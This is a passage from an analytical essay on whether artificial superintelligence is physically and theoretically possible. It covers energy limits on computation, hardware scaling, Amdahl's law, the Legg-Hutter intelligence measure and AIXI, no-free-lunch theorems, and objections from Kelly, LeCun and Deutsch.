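where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for at most

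20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

This is seven million times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, but it counts erased bits, and one operation erases many of them, because multiplying two numbers takes thousands of small logical steps and most of them discard information. If each operation erases a thousand bits, 20 watts allows about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 7,000 times the central estimate. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is more than 200,000 times the minimum under the same assumption.

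Carlsmith uses Landauer's principle to limit how much computing the brain could be doing. If the brain erases at least one bit for each operation's worth of work, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s should be enough to match it. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be higher, but he doesn't regard the method as conclusive. One reason for caution is that the principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) covers reversible computing, which aims to use algorithms whose steps can all run backwards, so that they needn't erase any. A reversible computer could in principle use less energy than the minimum for ordinary computers. Refrigeration can't achieve this, because pumping heat from a cold computer into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cold saves.

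Bremermann's limit, which is far higher still, caps the rate at which matter can process information at *c*²/*h*, the square of the speed of light divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. To reach it, a computer would have to use all the energy in its mass. Nobody knows how to do that, and a device that did would closely resemble a bomb. The limit confirms that physics sets no ceiling anywhere near the brain's performance, but it is useless for predicting what anyone could build.

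### Whether hardware is running out of room

Engineers could hit practical limits long before physical ones. Each step in scaling up human-level systems takes more money, chips and energy, so Genewein and colleagues think the central question is whether people can keep scaling for long enough. Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks they can't. He calls superintelligence a fantasy and makes the most direct case that hardware limits will prevent it.

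His argument starts from the movement of data. A processor has to bring numbers from memory to the circuits that combine them, and he claims that the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, so memory now fills most of a chip. A designer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

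Dettmers then claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains, in his view, came from features that designers can add only once, mainly lower precision. A chip that stores each number in 16 bits rather than 32 can handle roughly twice as many numbers. Designers have since gone to 8 bits and then 4, which leaves little room for further cuts. He expects improvements in how engineers connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. In the past, better GPUs offset the growing cost of better AI. He argues that without further GPU improvements, steady progress will require exponentially growing spending, which can't last.

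He is right about the importance of memory, and his claim about cost has some support. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, reports that fetching data from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 trillionths of a joule, compared with about 4 for multiplying two numbers on a chip of the same generation. On cost, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that gains in these GPUs have generally come with higher prices and energy use, unlike those in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century.

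However, the claim that improvement stopped in 2018 is too strong. Carlsmith's report puts the V100, which Nvidia released in 2017, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $10,000. The H100, released five years later, does about ten times as much for perhaps $30,000. Operations per dollar therefore roughly tripled, without any cut in precision below 16 bits. The long-run trend that Genewein and colleagues cite, 1.5 times a year, would have given a factor of nearly eight. But some of the slowdown may be due to pricing rather than engineering, because demand for AI chips has been so high that Nvidia can charge far more than they cost to make.

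Energy efficiency has improved faster. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that operations per watt rose exponentially from 2013 to 2025 among the chips that developers used to train AI models. Dettmers could reply that this measure includes the gains from lower precision that he calls one-offs. But a long series of one-off gains can form a trend, and the argument that designers have used the last one depends on his judgement that no others are coming.

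Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed, and systems in use often achieve less than 10 per cent. Fu adds that existing models do not yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and smaller clusters than those now coming into use.

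Better software could recover some of this waste, but going from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would be only a fivefold gain, and nobody reaches 100 per cent, partly because of the memory problem that Dettmers describes. When the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the burden of moving data, and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. Both can be right, since Fu's gains could last for several years and Dettmers is talking about what happens once they run out.

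Linking chips into larger systems is another way to increase capacity. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* reports that Nvidia's older eight-chip systems had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of memory, while its newer racks have 14 to 20. The extra memory lets developers run much bigger models at a reasonable cost, but Dettmers expects rack-level improvements like this to end soon.

Even if Dettmers is right, the argument from speed and copies could still hold. He is concerned with the rising cost of making AI systems better, whereas running twice as many copies of a finished system takes only twice as many of the same chips. If a human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hardware for a million of them already exists. If it needs 10²¹, only much better hardware would make copies affordable, and the end of progress that Dettmers predicts would nearly defeat the argument. The dispute therefore depends less on the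 future of GPUs than on how efficient human-level software turns out to be.

Part of his case concerns other matters, since he requires AGI to do physical work and much of his pessimism is about robots. He also rejects the idea of a system that improves itself ever faster, because he thinks linear progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. That would be a good reason to expect slow progress, but a collective of human-level copies could be a superintelligence without improving itself. In a comment under the name tim_dettmers, he has also argued that no silicon computer will match the brain's density of computation at 20 watts, because it would overheat and nobody could manufacture it. He may be right, but a machine can be larger than a brain and use more power.

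### Work that nobody can hurry

A bigger problem for the argument is that thinking faster doesn't make everything else go faster. Suppose a share *s* of a project consists of things that take as long as they take, such as waiting for cells to grow, and a machine does the rest *k* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in the 1960s to argue that adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If *s* is 10 per cent and *k* is 1,000, the gain is about 10, and if *s* is 1 per cent, it is about 91. However large *k* becomes, the gain never exceeds 1/*s*.

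A ten-year project that includes one year of unavoidable waiting would still take a year and a few days with minds a thousand times faster than ours. That narrowly misses the tenfold speed-up in the DeepMind bar. Speed alone can clear the bar only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the original time on virtually every problem. That seems realistic for mathematics and most programming, but much less so for medicine, where slow physical experiments limit what anyone can learn.

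The share of a project that faster thinking can't speed up isn't entirely fixed, however. Amdahl's law gives the gain from doing the same project faster, but a faster mind might design the project differently. A research team with a thousand years of thinking time between experiments would choose them more carefully, and it could run many at once instead of waiting for each result before designing the next one. People rarely work this way because their thinking time is limited.

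Copies face an additional limit, because some thinking has to happen in order. Let *w* be the share of a project spent waiting on the world, *q* the share spent on thoughts that each depend on the last, and *p* the share of thinking that divides into separate parts. With *n* times as many minds, each *k* times faster, the gain is

1 / (*w* + *q*/*k* + *p*/(*kn*)).

If a project is 1 per cent waiting, 19 per cent sequential thought and 80 per cent divisible thought, a thousand times as many minds at ordinary speed would finish it about five times as fast. The original number of minds running a thousand times faster would finish it about 91 times as fast. Speed helps much more than numbers in this case, which weakens the argument, because limits on memory make it harder to speed minds up than to copy them.

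In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (2026), Dettmers thinks that most work cannot be divided among many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Software engineering is an exception, he says, because a large program always has many unrelated bugs to fix and features to add. His evidence is eight months of trying to automate his own work as a professor, including grant proposals and email. A single grant proposal is indeed hard to split a thousand ways, but a field of science is easier to split, since thousands of people already work on different parts of it at once.

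### What a crowd of copies can do

Human organisations spend a lot of effort keeping their members informed. The number of pairs who might need to talk grows from 45 among ten people to 499,500 among a thousand. Companies cope by adding layers of managers, who pass on summaries of what others said. Genewein and colleagues expect collectives of AI systems to need fewer layers, because they could communicate much faster. An AI chief executive might in effect speak with every employee. Copies of one system could also be much easier to direct towards a common goal than people, who have their own careers and grudges.

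But being alike has a cost. If a thousand people independently estimate a quantity, their errors tend to cancel out. Copies with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each estimate has variance σ² (a measure of the typical size of its error, squared) and that the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The variance of the average of *n* estimates is then

σ² (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

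Averaging a thousand estimates with independent errors reduces the typical error to about 3 per cent of that of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of one half, averaging reduces it only to about 71 per cent, and adding a million more estimates would hardly help. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups benefit from diverse specialists as well as from numbers, and that it is an open question how far identical systems can achieve the same. An operator could give copies different training and experience, then duplicate whichever specialists are in demand. This would make the copies less alike, but it would also make it somewhat harder for them to share what they learn.

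None of these problems shows that a large collective of copies would do worse than a large collective of people. Firms and universities also lose time and effort to coordination, and their members often share blind spots. But a collective of copies that was only as efficient as a human group would have little margin over the DeepMind bar.

### Whether faster thinking is enough

The writer Vernor Vinge once asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would arrive at a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. A dog with a thousand years to think about calculus would still not understand it. Someone might conclude that making minds faster or more numerous never produces new kinds of ability, and that a fast human-level mind shouldn't count as superintelligent.

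The definition of ASI, however, concerns only a system's performance, not how the system achieves it. There is also good evidence that people can achieve things with more thinking that they could not with less. Human brains have probably changed little in the last ten thousand years, but in that time people have gone from the first farms to space telescopes. They did it with more people, more years and better records of earlier discoveries. A collective that could do ten thousand years' worth of such thinking in a decade would look superintelligent to everyone else, even if each member had only ordinary intelligence.

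That history shows how far ordinary minds can go when they have ten thousand years of experience of the world. Fast copies would do the same thinking without most of that experience. Extra time also helps with some tasks more than others. Someone who can't recognise a tune won't learn to by listening for longer, and if there are problems that no human-level mind could solve however long it worked, many fast copies of such minds would fail at them too.

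## Whether any mind could be better than a human mind

Running minds faster or in greater numbers only produces more of the thinking that people already do. A quality superintelligence would think better, for example by learning more from the same evidence. The existence of the human brain doesn't prove that a better mind is possible, so the case for quality superintelligence has to start from theory. It also needs a definition of "better" that doesn't use people as the standard.

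### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and found that most describe someone who achieves goals in situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They therefore defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under this definition, memory and reasoning count only insofar as they help the agent achieve its goals, and an agent could succeed through abilities that people don't have.

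The mathematical version has an agent and an environment that exchange signals. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The reward tells the agent what the goal is, much as treats do for a dog that can't follow an explanation. The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. *μ* is an environment, and the sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

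The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program, so tic-tac-toe counts for more than chess, and chess for more than a flight simulator. There are infinitely many environments, and if they all had equal weight, the sum would have no finite value. The weights also express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

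Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weight the formula gives it. After each step, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened. This is Bayes' rule without the rescaling that makes the weights add up to one. AIXI then works out the expected reward of every possible plan, averaged over the hypotheses, and takes the first action of the best plan.

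Suppose AIXI has seen the digits 0101010101. A program that alternates forever is shorter than one that prints ten alternating digits and then does something else, so AIXI gives the first more weight but doesn't rule out the second. AIXI also explores without a separate rule for curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that it does so whenever it expects to gain more reward later from the information than it loses now by exploring.

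### What the score establishes

No agent can beat AIXI on the weighted average, though many can beat it in a particular environment. For example, a chess program would win its first games against AIXI because AIXI would still be learning the rules.

AIXI is incomputable. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce it, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish. But computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The total reward in each environment is limited, so almost all of it arrives within some finite number of steps. A table listing AIXI's action for every possible history up to that point would score nearly as well, and any finite table is computable.

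This proves that such agents exist mathematically, but it doesn't help anyone build one. Even with only two possible signals at each step, a table covering a hundred steps would need about 10³⁰ entries, and nobody could work out what to put in them.

So the theory gives a continuous scale with an upper bound, and we can show that people are not at the top of it. Take an environment that keeps a hidden number. At each step it multiplies the number by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345, keeps the last 31 binary digits and shows the agent only the first of them. The agent is rewarded for guessing the next digit shown. To a person, the digits look like coin tosses, so they would guess right about half the time, however long they continued. But there are only about two billion possible hidden numbers, so an agent that checked them all could identify the right one after a few dozen digits and then never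 make a mistake. The program that produces this environment is very short, so the environment has a fairly large weight.

It is partly true that nobody needs to be good at this, but codebreakers do similar work, and they use computers because unaided people are so bad at it. The score measures performance across all computable worlds, most of which look nothing like ours. Genewein and colleagues accept that this criticism is fair, and suggest that one could count only tasks of current or future human interest. That would bring the score closer to what people mean by intelligence, but a strict version of this restriction would lose many of the guarantees that make AIXI optimal.

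A more technical problem is that a program's length depends on its language, so *K* depends on the choice of reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. Any general-purpose computer can imitate another using an interpreter program. A 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, though theorists often treat the difference as unimportant because the interpreter has a fixed length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that on some reference machines, AIXI begins almost certain that every action except one will leave it with no future reward, so it takes that one action forever and never finds out that it was wrong.

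*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting those environments. Genewein and colleagues defend the weights as mathematically motivated, but the mathematics cannot show that our world is simple in the language of one particular machine.

These problems make it hard to score anything in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype test that runs agents on randomly generated programs, but acknowledges that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Nobody knows what a human would score. The theory gives a clear sense in which minds could be better than ours, but it doesn't establish how much better a mind that could actually be built would be at things that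 matter.

### Whether "smarter" means anything

Some critics think no single number, such as the Legg-Hutter score, could summarize everything an agent can do. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the best-known version of this objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which most people couldn't do, but it can't do most of what people do. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, likewise objects that AI developers talk about amounts of intelligence although nobody has shown that it can be quantified.

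Kelly is right that there is no natural way to add up different abilities, but a mind that is better than another at every ability that matters is better overall, however much each ability counts. The decathlon works the same way. No fact of nature determines how many seconds of running a metre of javelin distance is worth, but an athlete who wins all ten events wins the decathlon on any reasonable points table. We need to weigh abilities against each other only when each mind is better at something, as with squirrels and people.

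ASI is defined as doing better than humans at nearly everything, so the definition doesn't assume that intelligence is a single quantity. An agent that did better than another in every environment would also have a higher Legg-Hutter score on any reference machine, so the choice of machine is much less of a worry.

Kelly therefore needs the stronger claim, which he does make, that no system could outdo people at nearly everything. He expects machines to exceed us in many dimensions, but he says that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything can't match a specialist at each thing. He compares this to physical machines, which as a class can outrun and outlift anyone, though no single machine can do everything that an average body can.

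Limits on space and power force a mind to trade some abilities against others, but a data centre has far more of both than a brain. Specialised programs are also easier to combine than specialised physical machines. Bolting a crane to a watchmaker's lathe would ruin the lathe, whereas a computer can store a thousand specialised programs and another that passes each problem to the right one. Under the definition, all of these programs together count as one system. Such a system would have the most difficulty with problems that need several of its specialised programs at once.

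Human abilities don't obviously trade off against each other. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* cites this finding against the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who develops Kelly's argument by comparing abilities to sliders, where moving one up generally moves others down. If Hoel were right, we might expect people with excellent memories to be worse than average at reasoning, but they usually aren't.

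This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Some brains may have more resources than others because of better health or genes, which would hide any trade-offs within each brain. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, even though every household has to choose between spending on one and the other. But if differences in resources explain the evidence, a mind with more resources could be better at everything.

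### No free lunch

Hoel and others appeal to mathematics for a version of Kelly's trade-off that no engineer could escape. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems for search. Suppose there is a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, and a function *f* that gives each solution one of a finite number of scores. A search algorithm tries *m* different solutions one at a time, using the scores so far to choose the next. Let *d* be the sequence of scores it finds. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

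Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where each sum covers every possible function *f*. If all functions count equally, then, no algorithm finds good solutions faster than any other, and an ingenious method does no better than blind guessing. Wolpert had proved a similar result for systems that learn from examples.

A small example shows why. There are eight sequences of three binary digits. One learner sees the first two digits and predicts that the third will be the same as the second. It is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. Another learner predicts that the third will differ from the second, and it is right for the other four. Any other rule for predicting the third digit from the first two is also right for four of the eight.

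The theorem doesn't rule out a mind that is generally better than a human one. It applies to people too, so averaged over all possible functions, a physicist predicts no better than chance. But physicists do predict eclipses better than chance, so the average can't be a good guide to performance in our world.

This is because almost all the functions in the average have no pattern. Among sequences of a thousand binary digits, for example, fewer than one in 10²⁹ has a description even 100 bits shorter than the sequence itself. The theorem weights every sequence equally, so the patternless ones determine the average, and nobody can predict those. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* says it doesn't matter if a superintelligence would be helpless in a universe of pure randomness, because we don't live in one.

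The theorem and the Legg-Hutter score give different results because they weight the possibilities differently. The theorem weights them equally, which leaves nothing to learn, so all agents are equal. The score gives more weight to simple patterns, which rewards agents for finding them, so AIXI is best. Someone who distrusts Occam's razor can reject the score's particular weights. But they could derive a limit on machines from the theorem only if they believed that our world has no exploitable patterns at all, and in that case human intelligence would be useless too.

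The theorems do show that every successful learner relies on assumptions that suit its problems. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell uses this to argue that there is room to improve on the human mind. Evolution fitted human assumptions to our ancestors' problems, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps of toolmaking. Those assumptions may suit protein chemistry or the climate badly. A machine with assumptions chosen for such problems could do better without contradicting the theorems.

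### Whether generality is the wrong goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, draws a different lesson from the same mathematics. It argues that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. People are good at what their ancestors needed for survival, and they seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their blind spots. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

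When LeCun made this argument online in December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis claimed that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, but argue that even if it is, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

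Hassabis is right that people can learn to do an extraordinary variety of things that evolution never prepared them for, such as writing operas and repairing satellites. LeCun and his colleagues are also right that this variety is tiny compared with everything computable. They disagree about whether to call this range of abilities "general", and the answer doesn't affect whether machines can be better than human minds.

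Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. An operator of such a system could make many copies, let each adapt to a different occupation and connect them. If each copy came to exceed people by a wide margin, the whole would meet most definitions of superintelligence. Their goal is too ambitious for the paper to be read as scepticism about superintelligence.

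Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea that a single system could be best at everything. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. Training one network on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity, so with a fixed budget a specialised system should usually outperform a general one. But this argument compares general machines with specialised machines, while superintelligence requires only that a machine outperform people. A general system could be worse than the best protein-folding program and still be far better than every biochemist. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might do well by dividing itself into specialised parts.

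They also argue that a truly general system is impossible, because if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. This would be a good objection to a measure that counted all tasks equally, but the weights in the Legg-Hutter score add up to a finite total, so a finite set of environments accounts for 99 per cent of the available score. That set might still be far too large for any real machine to handle, but ASI only has to cover the tasks that people care about, which are far fewer.

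### Universal explainers

Deutsch accepts that machines can think but denies that they could think in ways that people can't. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can understand. If he is right, no mind could be above ours in the way that ours is above a chimpanzee's.

Deutsch argues in Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, that brains are Turing-complete, so hardware limits the programs they can run only through speed and memory. If somebody builds a faster machine, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The remaining worry is that some concepts might need special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees, for instance, thinks that aliens might grasp things beyond quantum mechanics that we can't, just as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that special hardware could only be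 another computer, so an artificial device could compute the signals it would send and give a person the missing ability.

The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage in which Deutsch adds that AI will come through a jump to universality from something much less powerful. He thinks a program that gets better at pretending to think is no closer to thinking.

Much of this is sound, but it proves less than Deutsch wants. Being able to *run* any program is different from being able to *understand* anything. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a program for an alien mathematician without following any of the mathematics. A spreadsheet with enough memory can also run any program, and it understands nothing. Deutsch needs the further claim that the mind's own software can arrive at any explanation. That is an interesting conjecture, but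 theorems about hardware don't establish it.

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that he confuses what a system could do in theory with how well it performs. All Turing-complete computers can run the same programs if we ignore time and memory, but nobody would pay as much for a 1980s home computer as for a supercomputer. When the gap in performance is this large, the difference between speed and quality starts to disappear. Suppose one second of a superior mind's thought took 10¹⁵ operations. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce it. That person could have the thought in principle, but this ability would not help them cure a disease before the superior mind did.

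Memory raises a similar problem. A commenter in the forum thread argues that quantitative limits amount to qualitative ones, because a finite mind can hold only concepts up to a certain size. No mind is universal, since that would take infinite memory. Deutsch can reply that people break long explanations into parts and write them down, as mathematicians do with proofs that run to hundreds of pages. This works when each part makes sense alone, but it is unclear whether every important idea can be divided this way.

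Patel objects to Deutsch that some people's minds seem to work better than others' from birth. He says that more than a fifth of American adults can't do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and that identical twins who grow up apart have very similar IQ scores. Deutsch puts the differences down to culture and interests, and says that some trait nobody has identified might lead parents to treat separated twins alike. This is possible, but genes that affect the brain are a much more natural explanation. Even large inborn differences wouldn't refute Deutsch, though, because a slow learner and a fast one might eventually be able to understand the same things.

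Patel's question about cats is harder to answer. A cat may climb onto a worktop and jump at a door handle to open the door, even if it has never seen another cat do so. If this is a limited form of creativity, human creativity might also be limited, only at a higher level. Deutsch answers that the cat is running a sophisticated inherited program and isn't creating an explanation. He may be right, but his answer assumes a sharp distinction between animals and people that he hasn't shown to exist.

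Even if Deutsch is right about everything, he still accepts that machines could have far more speed and memory than any brain, which is enough for the speed and collective forms of superintelligence. He replies that people could upgrade themselves to keep up. But those people would be superintelligent by present standards, so his reply assumes that superintelligence is possible. He also accepts that machines can have minds like ours. In Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, he calls AGI inevitable, though very hard, and regards AGIs as people whom it would be slavery to shackle. He rules out only machines with ideas that no person could ever come to understand, a much narrower category than ASI.

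### Whether people are already near the limit

None of these objections shows that human minds are the best possible, but human minds may still be close to the best. Kelly asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He argues that intelligence must have a limit because temperature, speed and other physical quantities all do. It probably does have one, but his own examples suggest that human beings are a poor guide to where limits lie. The centre of the Sun is about fifty thousand times as hot as a human body, and light travels more than twenty million times as fast as the best sprinter.

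A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that it would be odd if evolution, which selects for surviving descendants, had also happened to produce the best possible performance at cognitive tasks. Bostrom goes further, suggesting that humans are probably the stupidest biological species that could start a technological civilisation, since our ancestors started one about as soon as they were able to.

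Biology gives more specific reasons to think a mind could be better than ours, several of which appear in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Smaller neurons would let brains do more computation in the same space, but ours are already near the size at which random openings of their channels make them fire by mistake. Long connections between distant regions seem to help with intelligence, but they use a lot of energy. Evolution also shaped human thought for life in groups, where being likeable can be more useful than being right. An engineer could avoid all these compromises, though silicon would bring others. These arguments make it unlikely that people are exactly at the limit, but they don't show how far above us the limit is.

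François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, gives a reason to think the distance might be small. In a recent post that Towell quotes, he writes that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into models that work in new situations, and no mind can be more than perfectly efficient. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where improvements eventually become marginal. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to the optimum. Machines would still be faster and remember more, but Chollet thinks people can mostly get the same advantages from tools.

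Theory supports the part about a bound. Ray Solomonoff, whose method AIXI uses for prediction, found how well an ideal learner does when it predicts a sequence of binary digits. Take the difference between its probability for each digit and the true probability, square it, and add up the results over the whole sequence. The expected total never exceeds

½ ln 2 × *K*(*μ*),

where *μ* is the process that produces the digits. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347, even if the sequence never ends. The ideal learner therefore makes only a limited amount of error before its predictions become nearly perfect.

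But nobody has measured how close people come to this ideal. They fall infinitely short of it with the hidden-number generator, because their errors never stop. They do much better on problems that resemble ordinary life, but that may be because hundreds of millions of years of evolution built useful assumptions into their brains. A child who learns a word from two examples is therefore drawing on far more experience than those two examples, and a fair conversion ratio would have to count that experience.

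Towell accepts that people are close to optimal at learning from few examples, partly because they score about 85 per cent on Chollet's original ARC test and AI systems scored much less. That comparison is out of date. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that a high-compute version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 per cent. The result shows that the test can't be used to judge how close people are to the optimum, though it doesn't show that such models learn more efficiently than people, since they learn from vastly more text than anyone could read.

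Towell disagrees with Chollet mainly about memory. People can consciously hold only about seven things in mind at once. A notebook lets someone store five hundred variables, but they still have to think about them a few at a time, and they may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose many parts affect one another at once. Chollet could fairly call AlphaFold another tool that people use. It also learned from well over a hundred thousand known structures, so it didn't learn efficiently. But if a tool finds patterns that no user can follow, it is doing some of the thinking, and a machine with this ability built into its general reasoning would have an ability that a notebook can't give a person.

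Even if people are close to optimal, small improvements in a mind can have large effects. Suppose a project takes a hundred steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A mind that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete about 37 per cent of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete about 90 per cent. With a thousand steps, the first mind would almost never succeed, and the second would finish more than a third of the time.

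## Whether people could find a way to build it

Something can be physically possible even though people can't make it, such as a second Niagara Falls whose water moves exactly as the first one's did ten minutes ago. AI Impacts mentions another example, which is closer to the problem of designing a mind. A hash function turns any file into a short string of digits, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. Suppose someone has only the string and wants a file that produces it. Such a file exists, and checking it would take a fraction of a second, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a better way to find one than guessing. If the string is 256 bits long, this takes about 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁷⁷ guesses. A computer making a trillion trillion guesses a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years.

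AI Impacts thinks that obstacles like these don't apply to superhuman AI. This is convincing for the Niagara example, because a second Niagara would need extreme precision, while minds keep working when their parts change slightly. The hash example is harder to dismiss. Guessing is hopeless there because a file that is wrong by one letter is no more useful than a random one. Engineers designing a wing, by contrast, can keep each change that slightly improves its lift. Whether people can find a superintelligent design therefore depends largely on whether a series of small, recognisable improvements leads to one.

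### What evolution's success shows

Evolution produced the human brain through small improvements, without any plan. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses this as one of his arguments that people can build human-level AI. If an unintelligent process could produce intelligence, people should in principle be able to do it much faster by using their own.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that our own existence is a biased sample. They compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. On either hypothesis, everyone who wonders how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we may learn nothing about the odds from the fact that it evolved here.

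How much we can learn from our existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, which gives a hypothesis more weight the more observers it implies. This strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, since that would produce far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the assumption supports this conclusion with almost no empirical evidence, which some people find objectionable. Under the common alternatives, we can learn very little from the mere fact that we evolved, so we have to look at the details of how it happened.

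Other animals provide some of those details. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent, but their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. We would still be here if octopuses had never become intelligent, so the selection effect doesn't explain their intelligence. In slides on the subject, Shulman concludes that this level of intelligence evolves fairly easily from such an ancestor, but he sees two ways luck could still have been necessary. The step from a chimpanzee's or crow's intelligence to ours might be rare, or the ancestor might have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

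Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. They think evolution should still make us more confident that human-level AI is feasible. That seems right, but the argument from evolution is much weaker than it first appears.

Another version of the argument proposes that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate what this would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, insects have 10²⁴ neurons between them. Allowing for other animals gives 10²⁵. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second it simulates, so fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would take

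10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

They give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model is, although the lowest requirement among the models they describe seems to be 10³⁴. A million H100 chips provide about 10²¹.

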